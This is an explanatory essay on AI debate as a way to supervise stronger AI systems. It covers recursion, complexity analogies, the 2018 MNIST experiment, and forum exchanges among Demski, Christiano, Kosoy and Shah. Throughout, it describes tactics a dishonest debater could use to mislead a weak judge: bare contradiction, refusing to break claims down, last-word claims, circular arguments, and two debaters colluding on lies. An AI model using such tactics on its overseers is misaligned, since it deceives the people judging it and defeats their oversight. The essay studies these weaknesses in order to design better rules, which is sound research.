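# AI debate and contrarian opponents: does the game reward contradiction when the judge has no shared premises to decide by?

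## What is a debate game, and why should it favour the truth?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict sets their rewards. The judge doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. Proponents hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, so that systems trained to win learn to tell the truth.

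A debate game that rewards winning may also reward bare contradiction, in which a debater denies whatever the other side claims, makes no claim that can be checked, and wins because the judge can't tell who is right. The risk should be larger when the judge and the debaters share few premises. Researchers have no agreed name for this failure, and anyone assessing it has to piece together the case from theory, experiments and the rules that later designers added to the game.

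### The problem of supervision

Developers shape an AI system largely by rewarding the behaviour they want. This works as long as they can recognise that behaviour, even if they can't produce it themselves. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one. But some answers contain flaws too subtle for the person judging them to notice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small decisions, most of which could defensibly have gone another way. It might also compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and build the paper around the most surprising one. A supervisor who reads the finished paper sees a clean result, and if the supervisor's approval is the training signal, the agent learns that the trick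 works.

One response is to have a second AI system look for flaws in the first system's answer. But an alleged flaw can itself be bogus, and the supervisor may be no better at judging the criticism than the original answer. So the first system should be able to attack the criticism, the second should be able to attack that reply, and so on until the dispute reaches something the supervisor can settle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) saw this back-and-forth as the natural limit of the idea and turned it into a game in *AI safety via debate*.

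### The game, move by move

The simplest version goes like this:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

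The last rule makes the game zero-sum, which gives each debater a motive to expose the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has an independent test of honesty. Without one, the two systems could collude on a consistent pair of lies and both be rewarded.

In training, one AI model can play both sides and improve against itself, as chess and Go programs have done. Human judges are slow and expensive, so a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and replace them most of the time. After training, a user can skip the argument and take the answer from step 2.

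The paper's running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge feeling certain is not a reason to stop, because a judge who had forgotten about the passport may have been quite sure of Bali after Bob's opening.

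Debaters in this game choose which answer to defend, so one who thinks Bali is right can say Bali even if the other has already said it. In a courtroom or a debating society, somebody has to argue the weaker case, so contradicting the other side is required. A debater in this game should contradict its opponent only when it expects to win by doing so.

A debater also wins by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent has given many. Competitive human debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues dropped that convention because it would force the debate to cover everything, when the aim is to follow the single most contentious line to its end. They saw a danger that a judge who hears one moving argument and one refuted argument may still believe the moving one. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence also need special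 care, since almost any single piece has a flaw. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

Debaters also may not switch answers. Suppose Alice has proposed Alaska and, faced with Bali, says "Wait, no... Hawaii!" She loses, even if Hawaii is the best destination, because she chose to defend Alaska and Bali was enough to beat it. "AI Safety via Debate" admits that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but defends the rule because its concern is with fully trained debaters, who would have opened with Hawaii. The rule still penalises less trained debaters who notice a mistake and honestly correct it.

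The same insistence on commitment also restrains a debater who only wants to object, because an objection to a specific step is easier to refute than a general denial. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that a particular lemma on page 1729 is the first mistake. By calling it the first, she accepts everything before it, so if Bob derives the lemma from earlier results, she can't then deny those results one after another.

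### A lie about a sum

A simple addition problem shows why a debate game might favour the truth. The judge wants the total of 12, 7, 15, 9, 11, 14, 6 and 17 but can add only two numbers at a time.

The honest debater says the list adds up to 91 and gives 43 and 48 as the totals of its two halves. The dishonest debater says 92 and gives 43 and 49. The judge can confirm that each pair adds up to the answer it supports, so both answers are consistent so far. But the disagreement has narrowed to the total of the last four numbers.

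The honest debater challenges the 49. The dishonest debater has to split it, and claims that 11 + 14 = 25 and 6 + 17 = 24. The honest debater challenges the 24. Only two numbers are left, so the judge adds 6 and 17 and gets 23, which exposes the lie.

The dishonest debater's other options would not have helped. It could have put the extra 1 into the first half of the list, or split 49 as 26 + 23, but then the judge would have caught the error at 11 + 14. It could have given the correct halves and still claimed 92, but the judge would have seen that 43 + 48 is 91. A false total needs a false part somewhere, and the honest debater can find it. Researchers call this narrowing "recursion". It also takes the judge little work, because each round halves the list, so a dispute over about a million numbers takes twenty rounds.

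The dishonest debater may instead be the one who objects. The honest debater says the total is 91, made of 43 and 48, and the dishonest one says this is wrong. The rules require the objector to say which half is wrong. If the objector picks the 48, the honest debater splits it into 25 and 23. If the objector then picks the 23, the judge adds 6 and 17, and the objector loses. Contradiction earns nothing here, because every denial leads within a few moves to a sum that the judge can do.

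That depends on a lot of agreement. Both debaters and the judge accept the same list of numbers and the same arithmetic. They also accept that a debater must split a disputed total when challenged, and that a half nobody challenges stands. Together these form a common foundation, meaning premises that the judge accepts and both debaters can argue from, plus rules for how an unchallenged claim counts. The game would be different if a debater could refuse to split the 49 without penalty.

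### The conjecture

Irving and colleagues base their whole proposal on the claim that debaters will find lying harder than exposing an opponent's lie. This can be proved for sums, but it is a conjecture for open questions in ordinary language. They present it as an empirical matter, and the answer could vary between settings.

The intuition carries over from the sum. A liar has to keep a false claim consistent with everything the judge might check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Geoffrey Irving gave a less tidy example in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Two people who knew quantum computing debated, before a judge who didn't, whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. If a debater misstates a definition, the opponent can point to an encyclopaedia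 and the debate ends. If a debater says yes, the opponent can demand the algorithm. The liar may then invent one, and the honest debater can try to reduce the fault in it to some algebra that the judge can check. Or the liar may say only that an algorithm might exist, in which case Irving thought they would "probably" lose. That depends on the judge counting the missing algorithm against them, which no written rule requires.

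If the conjecture is true, the authors hope that a stronger claim also holds, namely that in every equilibrium of the debate game both debaters are trying to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only its own. They also hope that ordinary training methods will find such an equilibrium, or something near it. The 2018 paper offers reasons for these hopes but no general proof. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), which analyses the incentives formally, notes that the original paper mentioned only briefly that the game is zero-sum and did not analyse the game itself.

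Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, a debater can steer the judge a good deal by choosing which true claims to present, in what order and in what light.

### What complexity theory adds

The 2018 paper's main theoretical support is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they require. The paper replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It then examines how hard a question this limited judge can settle with different amounts of help.

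With no help, the judge can settle only questions in the class P, which it can work out for itself. If one debater may make a single statement, the judge can settle any question in NP, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. For example, a timetable that satisfies two hundred constraints may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. Most researchers believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody had proved it as of late November 2026 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*).

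Add an opponent and the judge's reach grows again. Write H(q, x, y) for the judge's verdict on question q after Alice has said x and Bob has replied y. Alice wins with best play if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some opening x that survives every possible reply y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. When the debate may run for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and researchers generally believe it is far larger. It includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The result itself has older roots: Li and colleagues trace the idea of all-powerful provers persuading a limited verifier to work by Chandra and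 others in 1981.

The eight-number sum is a small version of one of the paper's own examples, counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. For n = 100 that means about 10³⁰ candidates, too many for anyone to examine. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob says which half she has got wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After about a hundred rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and subtractions and test whether that number is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

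Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, and the analogy depends on two assumptions. One is that both debaters play optimally. A debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their strongest moves. If the honest debater in the sum example had challenged the 43 by mistake, the dishonest debater would have truthfully split it into 19 and 24, the judge would have found no error, and 92 would have won. The right half is easy to find with eight numbers, but with harder arguments the search may take more computing power than any debater has, a problem that *Debate update* later emphasised.

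The other assumption is that the judge, however weak, never gets a small step wrong. A real judge might be good at addition in general but firmly believe that 6 + 17 is 24. That error would seldom matter if someone checked sums at random, but in a debate the dishonest player chooses where to lie, and after enough training it will choose that sum every time. I expect human judges to have more such quirks than a computer program does, and the authors concede that experiments are needed to find out whether people are good enough judges.

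Debate also requires that any evidence the debaters reveal to the judge be genuine, a condition the paper mentions only briefly. Two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody shows the judge the coin, because they can't break the dispute down into a smaller claim that the judge could check.

### The 2018 experiment

Language models could not hold a real debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a handful of lit pixels from each image. It named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when given six of these pixels chosen at random, and 48.2 per cent of the time when given four.

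In the debate version, two programs saw the full image and took turns revealing pixels. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither was trained to debate. Before each move, a search procedure simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and used the judge to score the outcomes, which brought play fairly close to optimal. The liar had an advantage because it played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted as the winner if any of the lies worked. In one condition, it had to name its digit in advance. In the other, it could change its answer during the game, and it won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

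| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change its claim | Honest wins, both claims fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player beat the random-pixel baseline in both conditions, and making the liar commit added 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and 14.5 with six. With four pixels and a liar who did not have to commit, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0 per cent of the time. These results are decent evidence for the rule against switching, at least in this toy setting.

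The experiment is weaker evidence about contradiction. Every revealed pixel was genuine, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show, and no move consisted of simply denying the other player's claim. The remaining errors are suggestive, though. The liar did best when claiming an 8 or a 9, for instance by passing off a 5 as an 8. The authors attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only lit pixels, which prevented an honest player from ruling out an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has ink.

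The same team built a second game, for human players, that came closer to real argument. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They may say anything, but each can reveal one true pixel. Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, can't agree, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they narrow the dispute to a single pixel. Bob's denial commits him to a rival explanation, which Alice can use against him. The honest player usually won, according to OpenAI's announcement of *AI safety via debate* (2018), and the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. These were informal games among colleagues, and the team published no figures.

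### Assigned answers and the lone adviser

In the image experiment, the researchers decided who would lie, whereas the proposal itself has debaters choose their own answers. Assigning answers tests whether honesty wins against a determined opponent. If the honest side beats every liar, a debater free to choose has good reason to be honest. But assignment also guarantees a contradiction in every debate, even on questions where two well-trained debaters would have agreed. A study with assigned answers can therefore measure how well contradiction succeeds, but it provides little evidence of how often a debater would choose it.

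Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, who may be wrong, argues to the judge unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate both with consultancy and with a judge who sees only the answer, and notes that some earlier comparisons forced the AI systems to defend positions chosen for them. The second baseline is useful because debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge no better off than working alone. If the experimenters give the adviser the wrong one of two answers half the time, a judge who believes everything it hears will score 50 per cent, possibly worse than it would have done with no advice.

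## How can an opponent win by contradiction alone?

The addition game defeats an empty objection because its rules force a challenged debater to split a total. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, considered what happens when the rules don't require this. Demski, an AI safety researcher, posted the question on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and described it as thinking out loud. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, and several other researchers replied. Nobody ran an experiment, but the participants discussed how a debater could win with a bare contradiction and which rules might prevent it.

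### A debater who won't show its work

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are again adding up a list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. The judge rules against the first debater to say something provably false, and otherwise sides with whoever seems more likely to be right.

Alice goes first and says the total is 92. Bob asks for evidence, and she says she has no incentive to give any. Bob then gives his own answer, 91, with 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the second. Alice calls him a liar but won't point out where he went wrong. She says the judge trusts her more because whoever answers first can pick the true answer, and that she wins by default as long as she gives Bob nothing to refute. Bob protests that she should break her claim into smaller ones that he can attack. Alice replies that the rules don't say so. She adds that the debate is too short to add up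 all the numbers, so the judge has to go by trust, and "I'm winning on that front". Bob swears at her, she uses that against him too, and she wins.

Demski never gives the list, so the reader can't tell who is right either. Suppose Bob is right. He could split his 50 into 30 and 20, and the judge could confirm that 30 and 20 make 50, but that wouldn't show whether the two parts of the list add up to 30 and 20. Every new subtotal could also contain a mistake. If each has a one in fifty chance of containing one that Alice can prove, and Bob gives forty subtotals, he has about a 45 per cent chance of making no provable mistake. Alice has made only one claim and one accusation, both too big for the judge to check.

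Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, provide a way to put this in terms of probability. The judge starts with some odds on an answer, and each message shifts the logarithm of those odds by

log [ P(message | answer correct) / P(message | answer incorrect) ].

Alice would call Bob a liar whether or not he was one, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the odds don't change. Bob's 50 and 41 don't change them either if the judge thinks a liar would have produced equally tidy numbers. The judge can then rely only on their initial belief, which favours Alice. Chen and colleagues treat competitive debate as "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, and argue that such a game always has an equilibrium in which the messages give the judge no information. This is a worst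 case, since the game may also have informative equilibria, and the paper accepts that some experiments seem to have reached them.

The judge doesn't have to rely on the debaters' word when one of them can produce something the judge can check. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel in the cat-and-dog game, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so Irving and colleagues treat his choice not to reveal it as an admission that she told the truth. Bob can't do this in the addition debate, because nothing he reveals would settle the total and he can't make Alice reveal anything.

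Alice's point about the time limit is also serious. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simple game in which debaters take turns revealing facts about the world, and the judge updates correctly on each. If each debater gets N turns and the answer depends on no more than N facts, an honest debater can reveal all of them alone, whatever the opponent does. If it depends on more than N facts, the honest debater no longer has that guarantee. Recursion is meant to get around this limit by letting one subtotal stand in for thousands of numbers, but then the judge needs a reason to believe subtotals that nobody has checked.

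### Three ways to judge

Irving and colleagues left the judge's instructions loose, although they expected a lot to depend on them, especially on how much the judge values making a better argument compared with exposing a flaw. Demski tried three rules that were more definite.

The obvious way to judge a debate is to pick the answer that seems more likely to be true. Early in training, this gives debaters little reason to learn recursion. The judge knows their subtotals are full of mistakes, so they get no credit for breaking a total down. Catching the other side in a mistake doesn't help much either, because when both debaters are bad, one being wrong is weak evidence that the other is right.

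Later the judge has the opposite problem. Alice is now usually right, so the judge believes her opening answer and assumes that Bob's objections are false. It hardly matters whether she can answer them. Even if Bob catches her in a lie, the judge may treat it as a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion. Alice can then stop justifying her answers and, after that, stop being honest. Irving and colleagues had described a similar cycle, in which debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose for a while to a debater that has started lying again.

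Staying suspicious doesn't solve the judge's problem. In the eight-number example, the judge adds up only the last pair, 6 and 17. The other six numbers enter the total through two subtotals, 43 and 25, which nobody challenged. A judge who refuses to trust those subtotals can catch the false 24 but still can't say what the whole list adds up to. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might work, but he wanted to see an argument for it.

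Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, defended honest judging. She suggested that developers could get through the early stage by training the system on debates between people, or by letting it observe people for long enough to predict how a judge would rule. Kosoy was also considering questions whose answers a person can follow in full, where an AI system could still be very useful because it would find the answers much faster than people do. The judge would then not have to trust any unchecked subtotals, and Demski said he felt a lot better about that version.

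Under a different rule, familiar from school debating, a claim stands unless somebody refutes it, and a refutation stands unless somebody refutes that. Demski called this rule terrible because it rewards whoever gets the last word, but didn't analyze it further. If "no, it isn't" counts as a refutation, Bob's 91 falls when Alice denies it, stands again when he denies her denial, and so on until time runs out. The rule would help early in training, since a debater who ignores an argument loses the point and so learns to respond. But once both debaters respond to everything, the outcome depends only on the order of speaking.

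Demski pointed out later in the thread that any debate of known length has a version of this problem. Nobody can answer the final statement, so a debater can safely use it to make an indefensible claim. He suggested ending debates at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn. Christiano thought the judge could deal with the problem. If a debater says "X because Y and Z" with no time left, the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident.

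The dialogue's rule that the first debater to say something provably false loses comes from the 2018 paper's vacation example, where Alice loses for switching to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues also suggested telling judges to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. Demski liked the idea at first because, if the first lie loses, each debater should learn to stay honest a little longer than the other.

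But the judge can punish a false statement only if somebody can prove it false. Early in training, the rule favours whoever says least, because a clumsy debater who gives details will soon get a checkable one wrong. Late in training, neither debater says anything provably false, so the judge falls back on their honest opinion, and Alice wins because the judge trusts her. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which tested free-text debates with quoted evidence, notes that real judges can't always settle whether a debater has lied.

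### Christiano's rule

Christiano replied with a rule for how the judge should treat unchallenged statements. When a debate has no time left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. When N + 1 steps remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of length N. If somebody challenges a statement, the debaters spend the remaining time on it.

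In the addition debate, Bob has said 50 and 41. If Alice challenges one of those numbers, they argue about that half of the list. If she challenges neither, the judge treats both as defensible and adds them to get 91. Calling Bob a liar gains her nothing because it doesn't challenge either number. Under this rule, as Christiano put it in a later comment, a debater who justifies its answer beats one who neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's.

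This reverses the incentive in the dialogue, but the judge has to assume that unchallenged claims are true. At first they may well be false, because untrained debaters miss errors. Christiano expected this to correct itself, because a dishonest breakdown might win for a while but opponents would learn to challenge it. Even with trained debaters, a lack of challenge shows only that neither side expected to gain much by attacking. Two conflicting answers might also both survive a debate of length N, and Christiano wrote that what the judge should conclude in that case is "basically the open research question".

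In practice, he and his colleagues told their judges to assume that both answers were reasonable. A debater whose arguments could equally well have supported the opposite claim usually lost to one whose arguments were simple enough to settle in the time available. He didn't think the lack of a more precise rule was the main thing holding the work back. Demski found the proposal incomplete and kept asking what happens to the original question after a challenge. Christiano pointed him to the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, under which the debate over the disputed statement decides everything. Demski said this was what he had needed to see, though it didn't clear up all his confusions.

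Li and colleagues have since strengthened the incentive to be honest in debates about formal problems. They designed a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does, which would include contradicting everything. The guarantee applies only to problems that break down into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way.

If a judge can check the evidence, they can also put a debater who has little or none at a disadvantage without recursion. In an example from *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), a politician asks two economists, one for and one against a higher minimum wage, to submit four historical examples each. The politician checks all eight, and an economist who submits one that doesn't support their side loses immediately. Both can easily find four, so the check alone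 doesn't pick a winner. But the politician can rank all the possible sets of four in a random order, publish the ranking, and promise to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. An economist with more examples has more sets to choose from. With 32 examples on one side and 8 on the other, the economists have 35,960 and 70 possible sets, and the one with fewer examples would win about one debate in 500.

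An economist who only objected to the other economist's examples would have no set to submit, and the politician could rank an empty submission last. The method requires a judge who can verify every example and commits to the rule beforehand. It also works badly when the two sides have similar amounts of evidence. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete in general.

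### The pressure to give a different answer

In the addition debate, Alice is the contrarian. Bob will become one too if the training setup pushes him to disagree with her.

The original proposal lets both players give the same answer, but if they do, training has no better answer to reward. Demski had therefore understood the game as one in which Alice answers first, Bob sees her answer, and Alice wins ties. Bob then needs to give a different answer to win. If Alice has given the best answer, his best option is a plausible falsehood, which he has to defend by attacking the truth. Scoring only wins and losses may encourage him to take risks. A player who is behind benefits from risky moves, as Irving and colleagues observe, and misleading the judge may be one of them.

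Bob's position also helps Alice when she refuses to explain her 92. A judge who notices that the second debater is usually wrong will give the first the benefit of the doubt, which is enough for her to win.

Kosoy had assumed that one debater would argue for "yes" and the other for "no", and found this version of the game strange. Even with open questions, Kosoy saw no need to make Bob disagree. The judge could give each answer a probability of being correct, p₁ for Alice's and p₂ for Bob's, then score Alice p₁ − p₂ and Bob p₂ − p₁. If they agree, both get 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the learning algorithm still has an incentive to look for a higher-scoring answer. Debaters who agree also get an expected payoff of 0 in Kovařík and Carey's model, where the debaters answer simultaneously and chance decides who argues first. Let v(a, b) be the expected payoff to a debater who answers a against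 an opponent who answers b. Swapping the answers swaps the payoffs, so v(a, b) = −v(b, a), and therefore v(a, a) = 0.

Kosoy conceded that debaters who agree have no incentive to look for holes in each other's answers. Demski also worried that, because the same neural network usually plays both sides in training, it may give the same answer for both long before that answer is any good.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, recommended making the game symmetric, as OpenAI's rules already did by having both debaters present an argument and attack the other's. Demski thought this addressed a different problem, that debates go badly when the honest debater can only criticise. When the two answers were identical, Shah suggested discarding them and drawing again, or moving on to another question. If almost every draw produced the same answer, training was probably finished. If not, the developers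 could use importance sampling, which means deliberately selecting pairs of different answers and correcting for that selection. They could also reward the system for varied answers and phase out the reward over time.

Demski objected to moving on to another question, because the debaters would learn nothing about questions on which they agreed. Drawing new answers to the same question might take a very long time. The random variation might also die out too soon, since most variations on an answer are worse than the original and an untrained system can't yet defend the rare better one. But he had forgotten about importance sampling, and when Shah brought it up again, he agreed that some version of it would probably work.

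Another of his ideas for countering the judge's bias towards Alice was to hide who answered first. The debaters might then argue about that instead, for instance by claiming that an answer seems to have been chosen to be close to a rival's. They could prove such a claim if they had access to each other's internal states. Irving and colleagues had proposed giving them this access because it would make intentional lies easy to discover, but it could also reveal who answered first and so restore the bias.

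Kosoy's yes-or-no questions with sides fixed in advance avoid the bias more simply, since the judge has no reason to expect either side to be right. Demski raised two drawbacks. First, the right answer to a complicated question is often "it depends" or "both are wrong", and debaters forced to argue yes or no can spend the whole debate on what the question means. Second, if debaters don't choose what to defend, one can no longer hope for an equilibrium in which both tell the truth, only that the debate exposes the false side.

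For open questions, Kosoy suggested using four AI systems. Two only give answers, and the other two only argue about them. A coin toss makes one answerer the proponent and the other the opponent, but neither the arguers nor the judge sees the result. The judge then gives each answer a probability. The proponent earns the probability of its own answer, and the opponent loses the same amount. Each arguer earns the probability of the answer it defends minus that of the other. If the judge gives the proponent's answer 0.7 and the opponent's 0.2, the answerers get 0.7 and −0.7 and the arguers get 0.5 and −0.5. The opponent still has a motive to give a different answer, but the judge can't discount its answer for that reason, provided the arguers can't see the answerers' internal states and so can't prove which answerer is the opponent.

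Demski relayed a more radical suggestion from Scott Garrabrant, which was that the debaters needn't answer the same question. Each could defend its own claim and attack the other's, and the judge would decide who did better overall. Two unrelated claims will almost never coincide, so neither debater has to disagree for the sake of it. Demski thought this solved his problem completely. Shah doubted that the usual setup was hiding as much as Demski suggested, and still thought that two answers to one question are easier to compare.

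### Which objections survived

By the end of the thread, Demski had taken back much of his case. He thought the pressure to give different answers was fixable, if a bit fiddly, and said that assigning the sides in advance "greatly reduced" his issues with honest judging. He believed all his concerns could be addressed if researchers gave up the most ambitious aim of debate, settling questions whose full justification is too large to show to a person.

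He remained sceptical of that aim because recursion works only if both debaters keep breaking their claims down, and a dishonest debater needn't cooperate. It could argue in a circle too long for the debate to expose, give reasons for reasons without end, or hide a flaw deeper than the debate can reach. Christiano answered that such arguments shouldn't persuade anyone. The judge should be very unsure of the claims at the bottom of a long argument, and that uncertainty should carry up to the conclusion. He also said the ambitious aim was the one he mostly cared about.

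I find Christiano's answer convincing against a circular argument on its own, because the judge would remain uncertain. It's less reassuring if the honest argument is also too long to finish. The judge would then be unsure about both answers, and a debater who started with more of the judge's trust would still have it.

### Arguments that only blunt the other side's

Christiano's rule also depends on a claim keeping its value when the other side merely denies it. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, examined what happens if attacks reduce what an audience learns. Their economic model is of political debate and doesn't involve AI. An accuser speaks first and a respondent second, before a public that doesn't know the truth and must decide whom to support. In a constructive debate, the respondent can only add information to what the accuser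 has revealed. In a toxic debate, the respondent can only blur that information, for example with contempt or a distracting scandal, and the public sees the blurred version.

Suppose the public thinks an accusation is 40 per cent likely to be true, and will back the accuser if that figure rises above 50. In a constructive debate, either party can reveal the whole truth, so the accuser can guarantee a win in the 40 per cent of cases where the accusation is true, and the respondent can guarantee a win in the other 60 per cent. Neither can do better against a competent opponent, so the result is the same as if the public knew the truth. In a toxic debate, the respondent obscures the truth completely, so the public's estimate stays at 40 per cent and the respondent wins every time, even when the accusation is true.

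More generally, if one party's gain is the other's loss, or if both are indifferent to risk, constructive debate has an equilibrium that reveals everything and toxic debate has one that reveals nothing. Under some further assumptions about how opinions and preferences vary, these are the only equilibrium outcomes. These results hold regardless of who speaks first or how strongly the public favours one side beforehand. But because a toxic debate leaves opinions unchanged, the side the public already favoured wins, as Alice does.

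Toxic debate can also leave the public ignorant when the game isn't zero-sum. This happens if each further gain for one party hurts the other more than the last, as when both parties dislike risk. More generally, revealing nothing is an equilibrium whenever no other outcome would help one party without hurting the other. Barring coincidences of preference, a toxic debate reveals the whole truth only if both parties like that outcome best.

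AI debate is zero-sum by design, so it meets the first condition, but it fits other parts of the model less well. In the model, the parties choose their strategies before they know the truth and can't depart from them later, whereas an AI debater can choose its tactics knowing which answer is right. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk conjecture that their extreme results would survive if the parties had private knowledge. A more important difference is that their model rules out outright lies. If nobody lies, criticism can't remove falsehoods and can only destroy information. The purpose of criticism in a debate game is to expose falsehoods, so the model includes the harms of criticism but not the benefit to weigh against them.

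It also assumes that blurring works. A judge in an AI debate reads both sides' statements, so if Alice calls Bob a liar, the judge still sees his 50 and 41. She can only leave the judge unsure what to make of them. Her denial won't make a judge who can add doubt 6 + 17, but if the judge can't follow Bob's argument, they may have no grounds for rejecting what she says.

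## What if the judge lacks the concepts on which the true answer rests?

A judge who can't add eight numbers still knows what a total is, but Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, considered a judge who lacks the concepts behind the true answer. In 2022 he asked readers to imagine travelling back to 1800 and telling a random person that they had played Fortnite, an online video game, earlier that day. An opponent who knows as much as the traveller says this isn't true. The judge has never heard of computers or the internet and probably knows very little about electricity. The traveller has to convince the judge that all of these are real, while the opponent only has to deny that they exist, and everything in the judge's experience supports the denial.

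Hobbhahn spent about five hours on the essay and offered it as something to think about. Rohin Shah, who also took part in the discussion of Demski's question, replied to the essay point by point. Hobbhahn then revised it twice and gave up most of his original claims, but left them in place so readers could see what had changed.

### The objections Hobbhahn gave up

Hobbhahn's first worry was that a claim has to break down into parts the judge can check in a reasonable time. Shah replied that the judge doesn't need to understand the whole case. A full justification of the Fortnite claim, built only from things a person in 1800 knows or can easily verify, might have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a debate follows only one path through it. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the two sides might argue about whether two balloons rubbed on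 hair repel each other slightly. (Rubber balloons came later, but rubbed glass rods would also work.) The judge can settle that without learning how a computer works.

Hobbhahn then pointed out that the traveller's claim has several necessary conditions, and the opponent needs to refute only one. He asked whether an opponent who had lost on electricity could then say "fine, but what about the internet?" Shah said that this should immediately lose the debate. The opponent gets one attempt and should use it on the weakest part of the case. The judge can then take that choice as a sign that the other parts would have held up better.

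Hobbhahn also suspected that some ideas, perhaps including string theory, are beyond people. Shah doubted that an idea would still be beyond someone who had a billion years to study every step an AI system took to reach it. He compared debate to chess, where two arbitrarily strong players can show a human judge optimal play that the judge could never have computed. But he accepted that a judge needs some minimum level of ability. A dog can't judge a debate about quantum physics, and if people are similarly unable to understand something an AI system knows, debate won't help them. Hobbhahn withdrew the objection in principle, though he still expected practical problems with ideas that take generations to explain.

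Hobbhahn also dropped his concerns about careless or self-interested judges, because a developer checking its own AI system has good reason to want the right verdict. He mostly gave up the worry that a simple falsehood beats a complicated truth, as when someone blames a housing crisis on the lack of rent control. Shah answered that the opponent can point out a false claim that the simple story implies. The story's defender must then deny the implication, argue that the claim is true, show that the error doesn't affect the final answer, or concede. Hobbhahn remained less confident than Shah about how rational even careful judges are.

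A reader who came across the exchange years later wasn't sure that Hobbhahn should have withdrawn his objection about ideas people can't understand. Debaters can narrow down a claim only if the judge knows what its parts mean. For example, a judge may need to know what a scheme is to see why a refutation works, but this abstract mathematical object takes a long time to explain to anyone without the background. The reader hoped that a debater could often state one property of a scheme and argue from that, without explaining the rest. This would work for parts of the Fortnite case, since a person in 1800 can imagine a picture that moves when someone presses a button. But if the opponent denies that any picture could do that, the traveller still has to explain electricity.

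### When accepted physics is wrong

Hobbhahn's doubts about deception lasted longest. He had imagined a physics professor who knows you well enough to convince you of anything in physics, true or not. Shah replied that this professor has no opponent, whereas a deceptive debater faces an equally able one who wins by exposing the deception.

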